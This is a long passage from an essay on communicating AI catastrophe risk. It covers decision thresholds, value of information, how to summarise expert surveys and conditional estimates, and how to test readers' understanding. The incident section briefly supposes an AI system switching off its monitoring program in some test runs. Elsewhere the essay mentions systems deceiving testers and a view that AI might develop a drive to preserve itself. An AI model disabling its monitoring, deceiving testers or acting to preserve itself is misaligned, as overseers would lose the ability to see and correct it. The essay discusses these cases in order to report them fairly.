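These results depend on the ranges the team chose, and they describe what patients should do if they weigh outcomes consistently, which real patients may not do. *Using quantitative risk information in decisions about statins*, a study of choices about cholesterol-lowering drugs, found that people seldom used numerical risk information. Treatment has also changed. *The Patients’ VOICE on Carotid Surgery; Insights From Focus Group Discussions* reports that European guidelines now recommend drug treatment for everyone with a narrowed carotid artery and suggest considering surgery for some of those with symptoms. A new simulation might therefore rank the risks differently, but the method would still work.

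### A safety law as an invented example

The same reasoning applies to AI policy, as an invented example with easy numbers can show. A citizen is deciding whether to support a law that would make AI companies pass safety tests before they release their most powerful systems. She supports the law if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of a catastrophe without the law, r is the share of that risk the law would remove, L is the loss from a catastrophe and C is the cost of the law. She sets L at 100 and C at 1, so she considers a catastrophe a hundred times as bad as the law's cost. She also thinks the law would remove 30% of the risk, which makes r 0.3. The law is then worth its cost if p is above C ÷ (r × L), which is 1/30 or about 3.3%.

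She starts by believing that p is 10%. The law's expected benefit is then 0.10 × 0.3 × 100 = 3, against a cost of 1, so she supports it. If a leaflet raises her estimate of p to 50%, the expected benefit becomes 15. She may be much more worried, but she still supports the law. If she instead learns that companies could escape the tests by moving abroad, so that r is only 0.05, the expected benefit with p at 10% falls to 0.5. That is less than the cost, so she should now oppose the law.

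Decision analysts use the term *value of information* for the benefit of learning a fact before making a choice. Suppose the citizen thinks r is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.05. The law would bring her a net gain of 2 if r is 0.3 and a net loss of 0.5 if r is 0.05. If she doesn't know r when she chooses, she should support the law, for an average gain of 0.75. If she can find out first, she will support the law only when r is 0.3, so she gains either 2 or nothing, an average of 1. Learning r is therefore worth 0.25, or a quarter of the law's cost. Learning whether p is 10% or 50% is worth nothing if r is 0.3, because she would support the law either way.

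Her neighbour agrees with her about everything except p, which he puts at 1%. For him the law's benefit is only 0.3, so he opposes it. Good evidence that p is 5% would raise the benefit to 1.5 and reverse his choice. A message presenting that evidence would both inform him and raise his concern. Reassuring evidence can inform people too. If the citizen learned that p was only 2%, she should stop supporting the law.

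Whether a fact is material also depends on a reader's other beliefs. If r is 0.05, the threshold for p rises to 20%, so whether p is 10% or 50% now changes the decision. Two facts can also be valuable together when neither is valuable alone. Suppose the citizen is unsure about both numbers, with p equally likely to be 10% or 50% and r equally likely, whatever p is, to be 0.3 or 0.05. If she learned only one of them, she would support the law whatever its value. Learning both is worth 0.125, because she could then avoid supporting the law in the one case where it is a mistake (p = 10% and r = 0.05). The carotid study added one risk at a time, so it could have missed risks that would change a patient's choice only in combination.

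### From one citizen to a whole readership

To write for many people, a communicator could use the carotid study's method and estimate how many readers' decisions each fact would change. She would first need to identify which decision they face. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin (2017), in *Informing public perceptions about climate change*, point out that people who want to reduce carbon emissions need different information from people who are preparing for extreme weather. A voter considering a carbon tax needs to know why floods are getting worse, but someone raising her house above flood level does not. Likewise, a power company's security manager needs to know how AI-assisted attacks work, while a voter needs to know what an AI treaty would do.

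The communicator would also need to know what readers already believe. Most Americans in the autumn 2026 Quinnipiac poll already favoured independent safety standards for AI companies, so more alarming facts about p could win over few people. Facts about whether the standards would work, or what they would cost, might change more minds.

Interviews can uncover gaps that experts overlook. The FDA guide describes a study of first-time mothers deciding whether to vaccinate their children against measles, mumps and rubella. Some worried about adverse reactions, but none mentioned the research that monitors vaccine safety. The researchers compared published messages with the mothers' concerns and found that vaccine sceptics addressed those concerns better than public health officials did. The officials had left out their own view of the vaccine's safety. AI experts could make a similar mistake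 if they explain at length how a system might escape human control to readers who already believe this could happen and want to know whether a law would help.

### Limits of the rule

Nobody knows the real value of p, which the example treats as a number the citizen can look up, and well-informed people disagree about it. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report disagreement among the 22 forecasters and specialists they brought together. A threshold helps a little, because people who put p at 10% and people who put it at 50% can agree that it is above 3.3%. But the threshold depends on r and C, which may be just as uncertain.

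Merz doubted that knowing a harm is possible, without any idea how likely it is, could help a patient make a reasonable decision. But American courts have sometimes let patients win damages over undisclosed risks that nobody had quantified. A communicator who can't say how likely a catastrophe is can still explain what would make it more or less likely, and how much a reader's estimate would have to change before she chose differently.

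*Conditional Trees* looked for facts that would shift people's estimates of p. Interviews with 21 AI experts and three highly skilled forecasters produced 75 questions whose answers would change the participants' views about AI risk. Skilled forecasters then estimated how much the answers would alter their probability of human extinction by 2100. The average question with an answer due in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Only eight forecasters took part in that comparison. It also measured changes in forecasts, which can be large without changing anyone's choice, as when p goes from 10% to 50% in the example.

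Some people refuse to weigh extinction against higher prices or delayed medicines. If they treat L as infinite, the law is worth any finite sacrifice as long as p and r are above zero, so evidence about the size of p and r makes no difference. Opponents can refuse trade-offs too. Someone who would never accept government surveillance of private computers will reject any law that requires it, whatever p is. Readers like these need to know whether a policy would allow something they refuse to accept. A single sentence about what inspectors would be allowed to do may be enough.

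Unlike a patient, who can act on a material fact the day she learns it, a voter who studies AI policy will also almost never decide whether a law passes, and she loses almost nothing by being wrong. Group loyalty makes matters worse. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2013) describes people using their intelligence to fit new information to their group's dominant position, with the sharpest division among those who understand science best. If AI policy divides people this way, learning that r is 0.05 may change few minds even though it should.

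The rule still makes sense for a leaflet, since thousands of readers together can affect a law. But the writer should add facts that help with the small choices each reader has, such as when the legislature will vote and who represents her. Sometimes readers have no useful choice to make. Fischhoff and colleagues were trying to improve warnings about Cryptosporidium, a parasite that gets into drinking water, when they found that testing for it took too long for a boil-water notice to arrive in time. Bottled water would have protected the most vulnerable people better than a perfectly worded notice.

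People want some facts for reasons other than making a choice, such as to understand what could happen to them or to keep an eye on powerful companies. Fischhoff suggests that firms may create different risks if they know that anyone can look those risks up, even if hardly anyone does. The European Food Safety Authority's *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* adds that leaving out facts people want weakens the rest of a message, and that people reject facts they think someone has filtered to manipulate them. A leaflet can therefore put the material facts first and direct readers to a longer document for the rest. Other people want to know less, and the judges in *Montgomery* accepted that a patient may choose not to hear about the risks.

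### Choosing facts for their persuasive power

A campaigner can rank the same facts by how much support each one wins, for instance by testing messages on a sample of readers. She would count only changes of mind in her favour, while a writer looking for material facts counts changes in both directions. In the invented example, a campaigner for the law might lead with "p is 50%" because it frightens people, and she would leave out "r is 0.05". A writer who wanted to inform the citizen would lead with r. Both would show the neighbour the evidence that p is 5%.

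In the interview *Baruch Fischhoff* (2020), Fischhoff recalls that in the 1970s technologists and engineers, including representatives of nuclear power and biotechnology companies, wanted his and his colleagues' help in making the public understand the great benefits and low risks of their technologies. The technologists and engineers had settled on that conclusion before finding out what people needed to know. A campaign that prints only high estimates of AI risk and low estimates of a treaty's cost does the same thing to argue against a technology.

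Campaigners also need material facts. Fischhoff applied his standard to persuasive messages because people who are willing to act still need to know how. Someone fleeing a flood, for example, has to know which roads are open. In an evacuation, the two ways of choosing facts produce much the same list, because nearly every material fact is a reason to leave. For the AI safety law, the lists differ once someone notices that companies could avoid the tests by moving abroad. A campaigner who finds that loophole could leave it out of the leaflet, but she would do better to ask legislators to close it.

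## Stating the danger: probability, disagreement and incidents

There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how likely one is, so writers have to rely on the judgement of experts and forecasters. They can quote a single survey of these judgements accurately and either alarm readers or reassure them, depending on which results they choose.

### Four summaries of one survey

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and 47% of those asked gave at least 10%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk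 from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%.

| What the writer quotes | The resulting sentence | What readers miss |
|---|---|---|
| The median | "The typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5%" | Nearly half said at least 10% |
| The mean | "On average, AI researchers put the risk at 16%" | At least half said 5% or less |
| The share above a line | "Nearly half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk" | How far people were from the line, and why the writer drew it at 10% |
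| One person | "A leading AI scientist puts the risk at 99%" | Another puts it at almost nothing |

The mean is so much higher than the median because a few very high answers pull it up. If ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.3%. Without the two highest answers, the median would fall only to 3.5%, but the mean would fall to 5.4%.

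The median is useful for describing the middle researcher. The mean gives every answer equal weight, so it suits a reader who has to make a decision and has no reason to trust one researcher over another. In the earlier example, the citizen supported the safety law if the chance of a catastrophe was above 3.3%, and both figures exceed that threshold. But if the law cost three times as much, the threshold would be 10%, and she would support the law based on the mean and oppose it based on the median. A writer with room for one sentence can avoid choosing between the two figures by writing, "Half the researchers said 5% or less, and nearly half said 10% or more."

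Quoting one famous person's estimate leaves out the most information. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. A campaigner and an industry lobbyist can each find a scientist who supports their position. Personal estimates also tend to cover different time periods and conditions. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Klainerman also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

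Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, but the team paid participants, revealed little about the subject beforehand and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Only about one in ten respondents had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, so activists probably did not dominate the sample.

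A bigger problem is that AI researchers are not practised forecasters. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems. By October 2026, Klainerman had cited a *Le Monde* headline quoting a complaint that OpenAI had "annihilated" someone's field of mathematical research. The 2023 answers are best treated as a record of what researchers thought then, although AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists the results of a 2024 repeat only as "coming soon".

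### Newer panels and what they count as a catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to question the same experts repeatedly. It also questions superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. Participants take some care over their answers. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three rounds, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

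The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth round, from May and June 2026, which defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance that AI causes one by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. The institute's summary omits the means and the spread of answers, so readers cannot tell whether the experts agreed more closely than researchers did in 2023.

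Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in up to three rounds. Of the 826 people the team invited directly, 20% completed the survey. Others volunteered, which may have brought in people who were already worried. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before.

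| Survey | What counts | By when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or social harm on a similar scale, from AI with dangerous capabilities | Late 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dying within five years because of AI | 2030 | Median 0.08% (slow progress) or 1% (rapid) |
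| LEAP, 2026 | The same | 2100 | Median 2% (slow) or 10% (rapid) |
| LEAP, 2026 | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | Median 62% |

For 2030, the Delphi figure is more than twenty times LEAP's figure for rapid progress. The two studies surveyed different people and used different averages, but much of the gap must come from the definitions. In the Delphi study, financial losses alone can make an outcome catastrophic. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that, with rapid progress, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach at least $93 billion by 2031. A very bad year for online fraud could therefore come close to meeting the Delphi study's definition of a catastrophe.

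The definition of a catastrophe is easily lost in news coverage. A University of Queensland news release (2026) listed the deaths, the financial losses and the collapse of democracy, but a hurried reader may miss the "or" that joins them. IDM's headline, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, doesn't define "catastrophic", and many readers will think of extinction. The article also gives about 3% as an earlier forecasting tournament's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century, but that was the median among the tournament's AI experts. The median among its superforecasters was 0.38%.

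Readers can also go wrong by combining the probabilities of separate risks. If eighteen independent dangers each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against this sort of inference because they never asked for a combined probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. Readers may also mistake the study's 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, for the range of expert opinion. The interval shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average, and individual experts differed far more.

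Chatbots' estimates of the risk vary less than any of these. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the estimates probably reflect published opinion. Quoting them as a further source would count the same people twice and suggest a consensus that those people do not have.

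### Claims that begin with "if"

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional statement. A reader could believe it and still think extinction unlikely, because she expects governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that someone builds it with current methods, and a 90% chance that everyone dies if they do, her estimate of the chance of extinction by this route is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. A campaigner may be tempted to quote the 90% without the "if", and someone who wants to reassure people may quote the 18% without saying that it relies on governments stepping in.

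The right figure depends on the decision. For a voter considering a ban on superintelligence, the relevant estimate is the risk conditional on no ban. An overall estimate may be low because the forecaster expects a ban, in which case it is not an argument against having one. Some of LEAP's forecasters reasoned this way, expecting smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

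Conditional estimates can also indicate how much a policy might help. The Delphi experts lowered their figure for dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to about 12%, a little under half, when they imagined governments and companies making practical, cost-effective efforts. This estimate of the benefit is rough because the researchers did not specify the efforts, and each expert may have pictured different ones.

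Surveys are hard to compare when their questions assume different conditions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put the 2023 question to people attending a talk by Soares at Harvard, but told them to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Even before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% band. Part of the difference from the researchers' 5% may come from the added assumption, and part from surveying people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject.

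The format of a question can affect answers more than the assumption it includes. Grace and colleagues also asked their respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, well below the 16.2% on the question with no stated assumption, although assuming such powerful machines should, if anything, raise the estimate. People who have to divide 100% among five outcomes probably assign less to the worst one.

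The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of that scenario. According to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025), it restored the question's original wording after readers objected. The expected share differs from a probability because an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario is also certain that most of the panel will not.

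### "Likely", "unlikely" and other elastic words

Writers often replace numbers with words because words seem friendlier. In one of Grace and colleagues' questions, "unlikely" meant 10–40%. Kestin and Soares used the same word for 5–20%, and called 20–40% "possible but unlikely". An expert who puts a risk at 7% would call it "very unlikely" in the first survey and "unlikely" in the second, and most readers see neither scale.

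This looseness is most harmful with catastrophes, where an "unlikely" event can still deserve a lot of attention. A reader who hears that extinction is unlikely may picture one chance in a million when the speaker meant one in ten. "Could" is even looser, since it fits any probability above zero. The simplest remedy is to put the number beside the word and add a count, as in "unlikely (about 5%, or 1 chance in 20)".

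### Agreement that a risk matters and agreement on its size

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a priority but gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sincerely sign it. People insure their houses against fires they do not expect, and a 1% chance of extinction would be far worse than most risks governments already spend money on.

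Survey results show the same separation. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 70% of the researchers who answered a question about AI safety research thought society should give it more priority, even though the median estimate of the danger was 5%. Field surveyed 111 people working or studying in AI, about a tenth of those he contacted. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so roughly a fifth or more of his respondents must have agreed with both statements, which would make them hard to classify as either worried or unworried.

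A campaigner is tempted to present agreement that AI risk should be a priority as agreement on how probable a catastrophe is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, asserts a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that people should address. It cites the hundreds of signatures on the Center's statement, Yoshua Bengio's 20% and Dario Amodei's 10–25%. The evidence for a consensus on priority is fairly good. But signatures do not show how many people would have refused to sign, and readers who see 20% and 10–25% right after "consensus" may think that most of the field agrees with those numbers. Grace and colleagues describe a 2022 survey of computational linguists in which only 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century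 at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. About 5% of the linguists replied, so that result is weak evidence too.

Someone who wants to play down the risk can do the opposite and treat a low probability as a reason to give it no priority. They can cite the 2023 survey too, in which 55% of respondents thought other people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Respondents could believe this and still want more safety research, since people may be worried about the wrong things. A fair summary gives both results: "Most AI researchers want more work on AI safety, but they disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is."

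### What research finds about admitting uncertainty

In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) uses the dossier to show what can happen when an assessment is turned into an argument. The intelligence committee had tried to give a dispassionate account of what it knew, but the government wanted a document to support its policy. The public version left out or obscured the committee's warnings about the limits of its intelligence. An official review found no deliberate distortion, but called the loss of these warnings a serious weakness. Investigators in Iraq later found no active weapons of mass destruction.

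Research suggests that stating uncertainty in numbers usually does not reduce trust, although communicators often leave it out because they fear it will. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier studies, most of which found that a numerical range around an estimate did not make a message or its source seem less trustworthy. Very wide ranges and vague admissions, such as "some uncertainty", sometimes did lower trust in the source. In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues found that people who saw uncertainty in numbers became less sure of the figure, as they should, but did not lose trust in its source.

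These findings support writing "between 3% and 7%" rather than "about 5%, though this is uncertain". They are less reassuring about a range as wide as "between 0% and 70%", which may well reduce trust somewhat, but a narrower range would misreport what the researchers said.

A range can also hide the reason for its width. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, participants who were concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. "Between 0.12% and 20%" sounds like the estimate of a single group that is unsure, and a midpoint of 10% would describe neither group. It is clearer to report the disagreement and explain it. Field found two clusters of beliefs among his respondents. Some saw future AI as a tool that its users could switch off, and others saw it as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. Knowing this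 is more useful to a reader than an average, because she can then ask which view fits the evidence.

The research on being open about disagreement is less direct. According to Kerr and colleagues, many studies show that people find two-sided messages more trustworthy than one-sided ones, other things being equal. Those messages gave arguments for and against something, which is not quite the same as telling readers that experts differ by a factor of more than 150.

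Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a number from uncertainty about the quality of the evidence behind it. AI forecasts need to communicate both. "Experts' estimates run from 0% to 70%" describes uncertainty about the number. "Nobody has a record of predicting events like this, and answers change with the wording of the question" describes the quality of the evidence. Kerr and colleagues report that calling evidence "low-quality" can make a message seem less trustworthy, so including the second statement may reduce trust. That loss is acceptable because readers should rely less on weak evidence.

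### What an incident can show

AI companies and government institutes sometimes report that an AI system has deceived its testers or broken a rule. These incidents are vivid and recent, so writers may be tempted to open a leaflet with them. Suppose a company finds that its AI system switched off a monitoring program in 6 of 200 test runs. The company has shown that this system did so 3% of the time in this setting. To argue from this result to a catastrophe, a writer needs separate evidence for each of four further claims: that systems will do the same outside tests, that more capable ones will do it more often or more skilfully, that nobody will stop them, and that the result will be enormous harm.

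Whether the aim is to inform decisions or raise concern, a fair account of the incident includes what the testers told the system to do, which safeguards they had turned off, how many runs there were and whether anyone came to harm. A separate sentence, clearly marked as interpretation, can then explain what the incident might mean. A campaigner might write "AI tries to escape human control", which leaves out the 194 uneventful runs and attributes a motive that the test may not have established. A company might write "it was only a test", as if artificial conditions made the result worthless, although car makers learn about real collisions from deliberate crash tests.

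Probability theory limits how much an incident should raise anyone's estimate of a catastrophe. If C is the catastrophe and E is the incident, then

P(C given E) ≤ P(C) ÷ P(E)

because C and E together cannot be more likely than C alone. The more people expected an incident, the less it can teach them. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance to a serious AI-driven harm event by the end of 2050, and a 5% chance to a catastrophe by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. Someone who held both views and learned only that such an event would happen by then could raise her estimate to at most 0.05 ÷ 0.62, or about 8%.

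She could learn more from an early event. The experts thought that if such an event ever happened, it had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. That makes an event by 2031 about 16% likely and raises the ceiling to roughly 32%. These calculations combine medians from separate questions, so they are only illustrative.

The change should usually be much smaller than the ceiling. The forecasters most often expected harm from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, and a power cut caused by faulty software is little evidence of whether humans could lose control of AI. An incident could also lower the risk of a later catastrophe by prompting new safeguards. But an incident that experts had thought nearly impossible would justify a large change, and a writer who cites one should say which experts had thought so.

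Writers can also avoid overstating an incident by deciding in advance what will count. LEAP asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because the models had already been released.

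### Five rules, applied to the leaflet

Blastland, Freeman and colleagues (2020), in *Five rules for evidence communication*, drew up advice for communicators who want to inform. Plus' *Be clear, be trustworthy* explains the thinking behind it, which is that communicators cannot expect an audience to trust them and should concentrate on deserving trust. Applied to the AI leaflet, the rules come to this:

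- Inform, not persuade. Give readers the median, the mean and the spread, whichever way they point. A campaigner who wants support for a treaty cannot follow this rule in full, but she can follow the other four.
- Offer balance, not false balance. Describe the benefits and drawbacks of each option, and give arguments room according to the evidence for them.
- Disclose uncertainties. Say what would have to happen for the danger to be real, and use numbers where there are any.
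- State the quality of the evidence. Tell readers that the figures are opinions, who gave them, when, and how many people declined to answer.
- Inoculate against misinformation by correcting likely mistakes before readers make them. One sentence can explain that "catastrophic" in the Delphi study does not mean extinction.

Balance is the hardest of these to get right. A television debate between someone who expects extinction and someone who sees no danger misrepresents the field, even if it looks fair, because most people in the field hold neither view. In the 2023 survey, 64% of researchers gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. A balanced leaflet would give most of its space to the views of the uncertain majority and mention the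 extremes briefly.

False balance is easier to spot on questions the evidence has settled, such as whether vaccines cause autism. No comparable evidence settles how likely an AI catastrophe is, so a writer cannot dismiss either the worried or the sceptical as a fringe. She can still reject false claims about what AI researchers believe, such as that none of them take the risk seriously or that they all agree we are doomed.

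### Rewriting two sentences

An alarming leaflet might say: "Experts agree that AI will probably wipe us out." The experts do not agree, "probably" means more than 50% to most people, and the 2023 question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. A campaigner can defend this version:

In a 2023 survey, nearly half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently powerless, although half put the chance at 5% or less.

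She could add that 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. A 10% chance of losing everything is enough to alarm most readers, so she doesn't need to say "probably".

A dismissive article might say: "AI extinction is science fiction, and serious scientists aren't worried." Its author can keep the reassurance that the evidence supports:

"In a 2023 survey, most AI researchers thought advanced AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but most of the researchers still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%."

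The author may want to cut everything after "but". That would leave two true statements and let readers go on believing that serious scientists aren't worried.

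## Testing understanding and the quality of decisions

A sentence can be accurate and still leave readers with a false belief. Someone who reads that nearly half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disaster may remember, a week later, that half of AI researchers expect a disaster. Writers can't find this out by rereading their work, so they have to ask readers what they remember.

### Listening to people read a draft

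The cheapest way to test a draft message is to have a diverse group of people say whatever comes to mind as they read it, which takes an afternoon. In the interview *Baruch Fischhoff*, Fischhoff recommends this test and says it costs essentially nothing and always produces surprises. He calls releasing untested messages "a kind of public health malpractice".

The surprises often come from phrases that experts find clear. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin give the example of a "100-year flood". Engineers mean a flood with a 1% chance each year, but many people expect one at regular intervals. "Loss of control" could also confuse readers of the AI leaflet, since one might picture robots in the street and another a chatbot that insults customers. When the writer simplifies a phrase, a technical expert should check that it is still accurate. The draft may have to go back and forth between readers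 and experts several times.

A dozen readers can reveal a misreading, but they can't show how common it is. To measure that, the communicator needs a larger group of readers and questions with right and wrong answers.

### Recall, explanation and inference

A recall question tests whether a reader remembers a fact from the leaflet, such as what the treaty would limit. Recall is easy to score, but a reader can remember "5%" without knowing what it is 5% of.

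In an explanation question, the reader describes in her own words how something works, such as how people might lose control of an AI system. The communicator lists the points a good answer should contain before seeing any answers. Two people then score each answer separately, without knowing who has read the leaflet. If their scores often differ, the list is too vague.

An inference question asks the reader to apply what she has learned to a case the leaflet doesn't cover. Suppose the leaflet explains that a treaty would stop companies from training AI systems above a certain size. The test could ask whether a hospital would have to switch off the small system it already uses to read X-rays. A reader who has only memorised phrases will have to guess.

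Guessing also inflates scores on multiple-choice questions. With four options, about a quarter of the readers who don't know the answer will pick it by luck. If 55% choose correctly, the share who knew the answer is closer to (0.55 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 40%.

Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin recommend using a randomised controlled trial to find out whether the leaflet caused any improvement. In such a trial, chance decides who reads the leaflet and who joins a control group. Without a control group, a communicator might credit the leaflet with something readers learned from the news. People who declined to take part can't serve as the control group, because volunteers are usually more interested in the subject.

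The communicator should choose what the control group reads based on the claim she hopes to make. To show that her leaflet is better than the best existing one, she should give the control group that one. If most people would otherwise read nothing about AI, she can give the control group a leaflet on an unrelated subject, which also helps to keep them in the study. She should test both groups again a few weeks later, since a voter still needs the knowledge when she votes.

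### Why self-rated understanding is a poor substitute

People are bad judges of how well they understand something, although asking them is much quicker than testing them. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After trying to write out how the devices worked, the participants rated their understanding lower, having mistaken familiarity with the devices for an ability to explain them.

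Polls about AI often rely on such ratings. In March 2026, 45% of US adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% in April 2025. AI changed a lot in between, so people may have kept up with it, or they may have been comparing themselves with neighbours who had also fallen behind. We can't tell from the question which explanation is right, and neither would show whether people could describe what an AI treaty does.

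Self-ratings are still worth collecting alongside a real test, because a reader who scores badly and knows it may look for more information before she votes, while one who feels well informed despite a bad score probably won't.

### Scoring calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. To measure it, the communicator asks readers to mark each statement true or false and say how sure they are, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100% (certain). Suppose one reader answers twenty questions like this:

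| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% |

She is perfectly calibrated when she says 60% but overconfident when she says 90%. Over the whole test, her average confidence is 75% and she gets 65% right, so she is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

The Brier score, which forecasters use, combines calibration and knowledge in one number. For each answer, the scorer counts a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtracts this from the stated confidence, and squares the result. The average of these squares is the score, and lower is better. A correct answer at 90% confidence adds only 0.01 to the total, but a wrong one adds 0.81. This reader's score is

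(7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) ÷ 20 = 0.245

Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would score 0.25, almost the same as she did. If she had said 70% instead of 90% on the second group of questions, she would have scored 0.225 with the same answers, so her overconfidence took away most of the benefit of what she knew.

Ten answers are too few to judge whether one person's confidence matches their accuracy. Even someone who is right 90% of the time when they say they are 90% sure has about a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer right out of ten. The communicator should therefore pool the answers of many readers and compare those who saw the leaflet with those who did not.

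Comparing people's confidence with their accuracy can reveal harm that a knowledge score misses. Suppose the control group gets 58% right with an average confidence of 60%, while the leaflet's readers get 68% right with an average confidence of 85%. The readers know more, but they are overconfident by 17 points instead of 2. They may stop looking for information or dismiss a friend who corrects them. The leaflet's writer could respond by saying more about what experts don't know.

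### Measuring an informed choice

A good decision takes more than knowledge, because a reader can understand every fact and still choose something that conflicts with her values. In *A Measure of Informed Choice* (2001), Theresa Marteau, Elizabeth Dormandy and Susan Michie developed a way to test for such conflicts in decisions about prenatal screening for Down's syndrome. They combined a knowledge test, questions about the woman's attitude to being screened, and a record of whether she was screened.

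| Knowledge | Attitude to the screening test | What she did | Informed choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Favourable | Had it | Yes |
| Good | Unfavourable | Declined it | Yes |
| Good | Favourable | Declined it | No |
| Good | Unfavourable | Had it | No |
| Poor | Either | Either | No |

On this measure, a leaflet could lead fewer women to have the test and still be a success.

Whether a choice counts as informed depends on the pass mark for "good" knowledge, so researchers should set that mark in advance. It also depends on which facts the test covers. If a leaflet makes women favour screening by leaving out its drawbacks, and the test leaves out the same drawbacks, the women may pass and the researchers would record an informed choice.

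Another common measure, the Decisional Conflict Scale, measures how informed, supported and certain people feel about a choice, how clear they are about their values, and whether they think they have decided well. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more conflict. *Effects of Web-Based Decision Aid to Support Cervical Cancer Screening Decision* describes a pilot trial of an online guide for young working women. The score for feeling uninformed fell from 42.3 to 22.5 among women who used the guide, and from 40.0 to 37.4 in the control group.

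That is a large improvement in how the women felt, but an appealing but one-sided leaflet might produce it too. For AI, less conflict isn't clearly better. Someone who was sure that AI was harmless, or that it would kill everyone, may rightly feel more torn after learning that experts disagree. The scale is most useful for finding out why readers are stuck. If they feel informed but unclear about their values, more facts about AI won't help them much.

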